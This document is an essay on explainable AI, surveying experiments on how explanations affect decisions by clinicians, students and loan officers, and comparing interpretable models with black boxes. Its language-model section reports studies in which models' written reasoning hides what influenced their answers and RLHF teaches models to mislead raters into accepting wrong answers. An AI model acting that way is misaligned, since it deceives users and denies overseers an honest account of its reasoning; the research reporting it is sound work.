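Students who saw race and gender in the explanation rejected the model about as often as those who saw the model itself. The students judged sensibly on the evidence they had, and the misleading explanations worked by leaving out what they cared about most. The experiment shows that fairwashing can mislead legally trained people, and that an honest explanation can stop people from approving a bad model. However, the students only answered a question on a form, and none of them was responsible for a deployed model.

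### Trust and correct reliance

People who trust a system more follow its advice more often, but relying on it correctly means following its advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Martens and colleagues list increasing acceptance and revealing faulty reasoning among the purposes of explanations, but an explanation can increase acceptance without revealing faulty reasoning.

For a yes-or-no decision, a person's accuracy is

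$$qa+(1-q)(1-b)$$

where $q$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ is how often the person follows right advice, and $b$ is how often they follow wrong advice. The figures below are invented:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
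| Explanation that only raises trust | 90% | 70% | 78% | 60% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 86% | 80% |

The explanation that raises trust makes people worse at catching errors, and with the worse model it lowers their accuracy by five points. If researchers tested only the better model, the explanation would look like a success.

An experiment can show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations but used only cases in which the advice was correct. In those cases, anything that made participants more trusting would have improved their accuracy.

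*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found mixed results across studies. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell right advice from wrong.

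### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The largest of these tests on professionals deliberately included wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

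Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
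| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. The clinicians had a visible clue that something was wrong, but still did much worse than they had alone. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted bone that the model is using age. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

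This failure differs from the one in the bail experiment, where the law students would have rejected the model if the explanation had been faithful. The clinicians saw signs of the fault but mostly didn't act on them, so a more faithful heatmap might not have helped.

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, so the result doesn't prove that they are useless against bias. A trial would need roughly 4,300 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point effect, if each diagnosed the same number of patients.

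The trial weakens a common defence of black-box models, that doctors who see a heatmap will catch the model's mistakes. But no group in the trial used an interpretable model, so we can't tell whether one would have protected patients better.

### Feeling informed and being informed

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) measured people's understanding in two ways. The study asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan, and assigned 100 to each of four groups. The first group got no explanation. The second saw the points system of an inherently interpretable model, a logistic regression with whole-number weights. The third got Shapley values and the fourth got counterfactuals, both for a neural network about as accurate as the regression.

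Participants first rated how well they understood the decision and what they could do about it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then answered questions with right and wrong answers, two on each topic.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application successfully (1–7) | Right answers on how to change it (out of 2) | Right answers on what other facts would do (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
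| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values felt significantly more able to change their application, but did little better on the test than people who had seen nothing. They did best of all on a third topic, whether particular facts had counted for or against them, with 1.52 right answers out of 2. Shapley values contain that information. The participants mistakenly thought they also knew what would happen if the facts changed, which can't be inferred from Shapley values.

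The test was harder than it looks because some of the right answers went against common sense. For example, asking for €3,500 would have improved the applicant's chances, but asking for €1,000 would not. People without an explanation probably guessed that a smaller loan was easier to get. If the model's decisions had been more intuitive, they might have scored better, and the explanations would have helped less.

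Counterfactual explanations seem to have made people worse at predicting the effect of facts the explanations didn't mention. The evidence for this is moderate, since the p-value was 0.02 and the study included 18 comparisons with the group that got no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals diverted people's attention, and warns that companies could use them to withhold information.

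Technical training may not protect people from this kind of overconfidence. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically but gave different explanations. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each action was. People with and without a background in AI both took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Those with the background also expected to be able to act on the numbers later, though the numbers did not explain any of the robot's actions.

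Self-reported trust is weak evidence that an explanation works. People may report trust because the explanation looks technical or because they want to understand the decision. Even a sincere report doesn't show whether they would notice an error.

### Persuasion with almost no content

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations could persuade people to choose a worse option. Fifty people recruited online chose a route from maps showing several routes and their travel times. A supposed AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. The researchers had written the agents' recommendations themselves, without a model, to exploit what people like in an explanation.

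One agent gave a long, truthful lecture on topics such as traffic signals and topography, and another compared its route only with slower ones. Each persuaded people to change their choice more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an agent that discussed formulas and 18% for one that flattered the user's "discerning taste".

At the end, participants could choose an agent to install in their car. Forty per cent chose the lecturer and 38% chose the selective comparer, so a company that measured only customer preference would have picked the two agents that had most often persuaded participants to change routes.

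Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that made a bad recommendation without an explicit explanation, and it changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. The difference of more than 30 percentage points overstates the effect of the explanations, however, because this agent also ranked the routes by speed in a table, which made it easier to see that its recommendation was slow. People also lost no time by choosing a slower imaginary route, so they may have agreed more readily than they would in their own cars.

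### When explanations improve decisions

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to predict when an explanation will help. Software computes an explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would gain nothing from it. Real people miss things, so an explanation can help them.

The useful quantity is how much the explanation adds to what a person's own judgment already contains:

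$$R(H,E)-R(H)$$

$R(H)$ is the best average score an ideal reasoner could achieve if it knew only the person's unaided decisions, and $R(H,E)$ is the best average score it could achieve if it also knew the explanation. Researchers can estimate both before showing anyone an explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did badly without help. LIME heatmaps and similar example reviews each supplied roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the useful information that people had missed. The heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the examples by 8.

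In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, because readers notice words like "terrible" without help from software. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

In the fake-review experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised people's accuracy, by 7 points (confidence interval 3 to 10, compared with 7 to 13 for LIME). Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on highlighting the right words. Perhaps any highlighting made people follow the model's prediction more often, which would help if the model was better than they were at spotting fake reviews.

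Professionals may have less to gain from an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

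*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a trial that gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others got help from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

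Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from better advice. On cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 89.6% accurate with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. This comparison also excluded some of the cases in which GPT-4's help had mattered most.

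Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping doctors recognise errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the list, whose first suggestion doctors followed 63–80% of the time when it was wrong. Doctors followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the diagnosis alone (25–31%). The reasoning seems to have made them readier to accept correct advice, which is useful with a model that outperformed every group of radiologists. Doctors rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed that the list was dangerous.

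GPT-4's explanations are also a different kind from those of LIME or SHAP. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning as part of producing the answer, and a doctor could check each step against the scan, whereas a list of Shapley values offers much less to check.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, describes a study of clinicians that provides better evidence that explanations can support correct reliance. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and counted both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice as success. Clinicians did better overall with explanations than without.

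### Professionals who became more confident

Two other 2026 studies found that explanations increased professionals' confidence more clearly than their accuracy. One of them, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared eight versions of Shapley values in a financial risk setting. None improved analysts' performance, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident in their decisions.

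He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 past cases. Compared with doses chosen by three specialists, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with both the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The clinicians saw the same cases under all three conditions, always in that order and at least a week apart, so practice could account for some of both increases.

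The developers had also adjusted the explanation software until specialists agreed that its output matched medical knowledge. The share of items they judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. This made the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If the dosing model relied on something medically absurd, the adjustment could hide that from the doctors who most needed to know.

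In another test on ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors, so the doctors were responding to the content of the explanations. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and a doctor who becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation is reacting correctly.

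### Warnings about an explanation's limits

Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student that the explanations described correlations, not causes, and most of those who saw a misleading explanation still approved the model. This suggests that such a warning isn't enough, but the experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning had any effect. The warning also didn't address the main problem, which was that a model could use race even if its explanation never mentioned race.

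A general warning that explanations may be wrong also doesn't identify which ones are wrong. In the invented example above, it might return people from the second row of the table to the first. They would catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and with the better model their accuracy would fall from 78% to 74%. A specific warning, such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", could help doctors both catch more errors and accept more good advice, because they would know when to be suspicious, but the hospital would have to discover the fault first.

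*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, recommends telling clinicians about a system's intended use, limits and uncertainty so that they can decide whether to trust it, check it or reject it. This advice is sensible, but it needs to be tested in the same way as the explanations.

Encouraging people to question the model may help more than a disclaimer. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The evidence concerns recommendations rather than explanations, but it comes from loan officers at work.

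Letting people ask their own questions may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students software that could show how the bail model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of them would have deployed the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the earlier finding, because these students could look for the information that the misleading explanations left out.

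### From short tasks to banks and hospitals

Most of these experiments assume that people want the right answer. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants advised a lender on real loans using an AI's predictions of default. Each participant decided whether the lender should make one or both of two $10,000 loans, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025). When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants became more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

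But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. A bank could therefore supply faithful explanations that its loan officers prefer not to read. An experiment that shows everyone the explanation would not detect this avoidance.

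Medical experiments leave out other parts of real practice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study of physicians, notes that doctors normally have a patient's history and more than two possible treatments to consider. It did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and acknowledges that they probably assumed it had. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* used invented patients, whom the clinicians could not examine, and its researchers suspected that some clinicians had rushed the questionnaire.

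These differences push the results in different directions. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check a strange prediction, and more information to check it against, but at the end of a long shift may accept it without looking at the heatmap. A half-hour experiment also can't show whether, over several months, doctors would learn where a model tends to fail or stop checking a model that is usually right.

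The frequency of errors also matters. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model made the predictions for half of the AI-assisted cases. A hospital would hope for far fewer wrong predictions, but rare errors may be harder to notice.

A hospital could learn more by testing its own doctors on past cases in the software they normally use. It would include cases the model got wrong and hide the heatmap at random. The hospital would need about 93 independent reviews of wrong predictions with the heatmap and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% of errors caught to 70%. If the doctors caught no more errors with the heatmap, the hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard. The hospital could still use the model, but only if the model's record justified using it without the heatmap.

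## Whether interpretable models can replace black-box models

A hospital whose heatmaps catch no errors can rely on the model's track record alone, or it can look for an interpretable model that its doctors can understand. Rudin argues that interpretable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes. If so, people could avoid most of the problems with LIME and SHAP by using models that don't need them. But if interpretable models are much less accurate, replacing a black box with one would lead to more wrong decisions, and someone would have to decide whether interpretability is worth that.

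### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of borrowers' incomes and missed payments. Once such data is well prepared, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complicated classifiers and much simpler ones. She thinks people believe otherwise partly because of diagrams like one from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

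She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could understand the results, they found and fixed mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark that gives every method the same finished dataset can't measure this benefit.

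Her best-known example is the prediction of rearrest. CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules, produced this model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
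4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS, the secret risk score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that COMPAS and an interpretable model had similar true-positive and false-positive rates on the Broward County data.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a fourth rule would be worth adding only if it corrected at least one training case in a hundred. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses theorems to discard large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for these data in under a minute.

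The comparison is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning tools predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones, but that may be because nothing in a defendant's file predicts rearrest very well. The first rule also uses sex, which many people would object to, though they can at least see that it does.

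Another of her examples is a points system for arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, another for any arrest under a local ordinance and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and it takes one away from anyone aged 40 or over. The total $s$ converts to a risk of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-1)}}$$

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73%. Someone released at 45 with the same record has 0 points and a risk of 27%. A judge can see that age accounts for the whole difference, and can work out how correcting a wrongly recorded arrest would change the score.

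### Comparisons on tables

Rule lists are at the simple end of the range. The interpretable model that does best in large comparisons is usually the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a separate grid for some pairs of features:

$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$ and $f_{jk}$ is the grid for features $j$ and $k$. A lender can plot the curve for income and see what any income contributes, whereas SHAP gives only the contribution of the applicant's current income.

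Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets that they had selected by hand from 1,053. For yes-or-no outcomes they measured AUC, which for a lender is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays. Guessing scores 0.5. The following results are for models after tuning, with several versions of each combined where that was possible:

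| What the model predicts | Cases | Logistic regression | EBM | Best single black box | EBM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious payment trouble | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.017 |
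| Employees' access to resources at Amazon | 32,769 | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.041 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |

Combining many EBMs makes the result harder to read, but with default settings the EBM scored at most 0.005 lower on these six datasets.

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM performed almost as well as any other model. Logistic regression was clearly worse, so a study that uses it as the only interpretable model will overstate the performance lost by requiring interpretability. The Amazon data consist entirely of categories, mostly codes for things like managers and job titles, which are not the meaningful features Rudin has in mind.

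The coupon data probably show a different limit. A coupon for a bar might appeal to someone driving alone in the evening but not to the same person with a child in the car, so its appeal depends on the coupon, the hour and the passenger together. An EBM has terms for pairs of features but not for all three at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models perform worse where such higher-order interactions dominate. For example, the EBM's typical error in predicting a physical property of proteins was 45% larger than the best network's.

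Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, so their benchmark tested simple models without the careful preparation that Rudin says makes them competitive. They also excluded datasets that need to be split by time. But a bank trains its model on past borrowers and applies it to future ones, and the small gaps in the table might widen, vanish or reverse when the economy changes.

The best black boxes have improved since then. Many are now tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial. They take the lender's past cases and the new applicant's data as input and make a prediction without further training. The benchmark's leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), from November, gives one of them, Kumo-Tabular, an Elo rating of 1,957. Tuned and combined versions of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, rate 1,411, the EBM 1,254 and linear models 988. These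 ratings imply that the EBM would lose to Kumo-Tabular on about 98% of datasets and to LightGBM on about 71%. Rankings change quickly, and in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), from the same month, a new version of a rival called LimiX-2 is ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

Elo ratings don't account for the size of a win, so winning by 0.0001 counts as much as winning by 0.1. The ratings are therefore consistent with tiny gaps on credit data, but they don't show that the gaps are still tiny there for the newest networks. With default settings, the EBM rates 1,192, about level with LightGBM at 1,184 and XGBoost at 1,209. This used to be a good argument for the EBM in organisations with no time for tuning, but the new networks don't need tuning either.

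In lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest foundation models performed best on average. Their advantage was largest on datasets with few cases or very few defaults, so a bank launching a new kind of loan may gain more from a black box than one with records of a million past car loans.

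The gap practically disappears in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). An EBM scored 0.8430, the boosted-tree program CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, a foundation model, 0.8440. The EBM was within 0.005 of every competitor, a margin the study had fixed in advance. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM a tenth of a second and TabICL 19 minutes on a graphics processor. As the title suggests, leakage, meaning features that give away the answer, mattered more to reported accuracy than the type of model. A reader may be able to spot such a feature in an EBM by its suspiciously steep curve.

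Choosing among interpretable models takes some work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which method would do best. Trying one decision tree is therefore not enough to show that a company needs a black box.

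Researchers are also trying to combine the two kinds of model. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into components people can label. The network matched XGBoost on some datasets and did slightly worse on others. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a different approach called GAMformer, a pretrained network that reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model. The decision is calculated from those curves, so nobody needs to explain the network to a borrower.

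### What one percentage point means

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications. A black-box model that is right in 90% of cases makes 10,000 wrong decisions, and an interpretable model that is right in 89% makes 11,000. Replacing the black box with the interpretable model therefore adds 1,000 wrong decisions.

The switch would affect more than 1,000 people. If the models disagree on 5,000 applications, exactly one of them is right each time. For the black box to be right 1,000 more times overall, it must be right on 3,000 of those applications and the interpretable model on 2,000. Switching to the interpretable model would therefore make 3,000 correct decisions wrong and correct 2,000 wrong ones. The models may also make different kinds of errors. A thousand extra refusals of good customers would harm different people, and to a different degree, than a thousand extra bad loans.

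A gap of 0.01 in AUC is not one percentage point of accuracy. To convert the figures for serious payment trouble, suppose that a lender has 100,000 applicants, that 7% of them would default, that it refuses the riskiest 20%, and that the scores of defaulters and other applicants follow bell curves of equal width. Using the best black box, the lender refuses about 5,040 of the 7,000 defaulters. Using the EBM, it accepts about 28 more defaulters and refuses about 28 more good customers, which makes about 56 extra wrong decisions. Using logistic regression, it makes about 710 extra wrong decisions.

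The benefits of a readable model could easily outweigh 56 extra errors. If applicants and staff can see exactly how each entry affects the score, they need to catch only 56 decisions based on mistyped data to make up for those errors. Nobody seems to have measured how many they would catch. The argument is harder to make for 710 extra errors, and for a cancer test a much smaller number might be too many.

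### How a readable model can mislead

Reading a model correctly shows what it computes, which may still give a false impression of the world. Suppose salary and monthly bank deposits are nearly equal for almost everyone, and measure both in the same units. The three scores

$$\text{salary},\qquad \text{deposits},\qquad 3\times\text{salary}-2\times\text{deposits}$$

are then nearly equal too, and training could produce any of them. Someone who reads the third will conclude that larger deposits make a borrower riskier. That is true of the score and probably false of borrowers. It also does real harm to the few people whose deposits exceed their salary, perhaps because they have a second job.

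This is another example of model multiplicity, which also affects EBMs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) fitted several kinds of additive model to the same data and found that they suggested different insights. Models that rely on very few features are easier to read partly because they leave things out, and the paper found that they could miss patterns and treat small groups unfairly.

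In a well-known example from 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of pneumonia deaths in which having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Because the model was additive, doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. In a black box the same pattern might have gone unnoticed, though LIME or SHAP might also have exposed it.

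People don't always notice a model's mistakes, even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. So some of the clinicians who missed the model's bias in the heatmap trial might have missed it in a readable model too.

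### Images

A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She thinks researchers can still build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

She helped to develop one attempt, ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues described in *This Looks Like That* in 2019. The network learns a set of typical patches from its training photographs, such as the head of a particular species of bird. It compares a new photograph with each patch and adds up weighted similarity scores to choose a species. A user can see how much each patch contributed to the choice. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design at distinguishing 200 species.

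A loss of 3.5 points would mean 3,500 more mistakes per 100,000 images, which is a lot if the images are scans. The more basic problem is that a deep network still calculates the similarity scores, so people can see how the scores are added up but not how the network arrived at them. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, or even the traces left by JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike to a person.

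Concept bottleneck models have a similar structure. One network estimates features a radiologist would recognise in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a simple second stage grades the arthritis from those estimates. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found such models competitive with ordinary networks. A doctor who disagrees about a bone spur can change that estimate and see the new grade, which a heatmap doesn't allow. But someone has to know in advance which concepts matter and label them in thousands of images, and the grade won't reflect signs of the disease that aren't among those concepts.

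### Language models built to be readable

The strongest language models are networks with billions of weights or more, and no rule list or additive model can write a paragraph. Researchers trying to design interpretable language models therefore keep a large network and make part of it readable.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, puts a layer of named concepts between a language model and its output. The resulting models were competitive with black boxes at classifying text, and sometimes better. A complaints department could realistically use such a model to sort complaints. Generating open-ended text is much harder, because the list of concepts has to cover anything someone might want to say.

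In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues tried another design in *Backpack Language Models*. Their model gives each word several fixed vectors, roughly corresponding to its senses, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. With 170 million parameters, it matched GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million. People can inspect the sum, but the weights come from an ordinary black-box network.

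In late 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights were zero. Because these models had so few connections, the researchers could trace complete mechanisms, including one that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation in computer code. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. That makes the approach impractical for frontier models, but researchers may still learn how ordinary models work by studying small sparse ones.

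The largest attempt of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has eight billion parameters and routes much of its prediction through concepts that people can label. Guide Labs reported that it performs comparably to models trained on several times as much data. One of the company's founders, Julius Adebayo, led the test in which scrambling a network left some heatmaps almost unchanged. Steerling-8B is large enough for many practical tasks but far smaller than the strongest systems, and users still have to trust that the labels fit the concepts.

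### The three criticisms applied to language models

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call self-explanation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. These explanations can be a poor account of how the model reached its answer, even though they seem to avoid Rudin's objection because no second model is approximating the first.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one test, they gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on a new question. In another, the person asking suggested a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer more often. The suggestion reduced accuracy more, by 36 percentage points for one model on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written reasoning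 gave other grounds for the wrong answers. Of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read, only one mentioned the real influence.

Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked such models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and these rates may not hold for current ones. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted, so the reasoning could still accurately record the rest of the work, such as the steps of a long calculation.

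Better training might prevent many omissions like this, because nothing in principle stops a language model from mentioning the hint. LIME's errors are harder to avoid because it uses a straight line, which will usually be somewhat wrong about a curved model.

The second criticism, disagreement, returns when researchers look inside the network instead of reading its words. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. It could be computing either of these:

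$$(A\ \text{or}\ B)\ \text{and not}\ (A\ \text{and}\ B)$$

$$(A\ \text{and not}\ B)\ \text{or}\ (B\ \text{and not}\ A)$$

Examining a network's internals may not identify a single correct explanation of how it works. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several parts of the same network that could each reproduce its behaviour, and several incompatible algorithms that passed the usual tests for matching its internal steps. A frontier model has vastly more parts, so a researcher who finds one convincing account of it can't assume it is the only one. Some of these accounts may still be good enough for a practical purpose, such as predicting what happens if someone disables a component.

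As for manipulation, a developer shapes a language model's explanations whenever it trains the model on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge models' answers within a few minutes, before and after training on human feedback (RLHF). The training made the models more persuasive but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about a long text 24 percentage points more often than before, and wrong computer programs 18 points more often. This happened without the developers asking for deception, because they rewarded explanations that raters liked, and raters can't always tell a persuasive argument from a correct one.

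A company with worse motives could presumably train a model never to mention an applicant's sex in its reasons. It would have to do this only once, whereas the bank that picks a convenient counterfactual has to pick one for each applicant.

Readers can still check the content of a self-explanation, as the radiologists could with GPT-4's reasoning. If a model gives clause 14 as the reason a contract ends on 1 March, a lawyer can read the clause to check the answer, even if the explanation isn't faithful.

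### Where replacement is practical

When decisions are based on tabular data with meaningful features, a lender or hospital can usually build an EBM or a points system in a few days and compare it with the black box on its own recent cases. It should decide beforehand how large a gap in accuracy it would accept, as the cardiovascular study did. On consumer credit and screening data, the gap is often so small that the black box would be hard to defend on accuracy alone. Where the gap is larger, the developer can look for the missing interaction and add it as a new feature, which Rudin would expect to close the gap.

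A hospital may be able to use a concept bottleneck model for images when doctors agree on what to look for. Otherwise, and for nearly all uses of language models that involve writing or open-ended reasoning, demanding an interpretable replacement amounts to demanding that nobody use the system. The practical options are to validate the black-box model, restrict its use or do without it.

Afroogh and colleagues favour validation, in which qualified experts certify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain its internal workings. This suits tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known, such as reading a scan before a biopsy. It works poorly for parole decisions, because a prisoner wrongly classified as dangerous stays in prison and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Validating essays and legal advice is also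 difficult, since experts may disagree about which answers are good.

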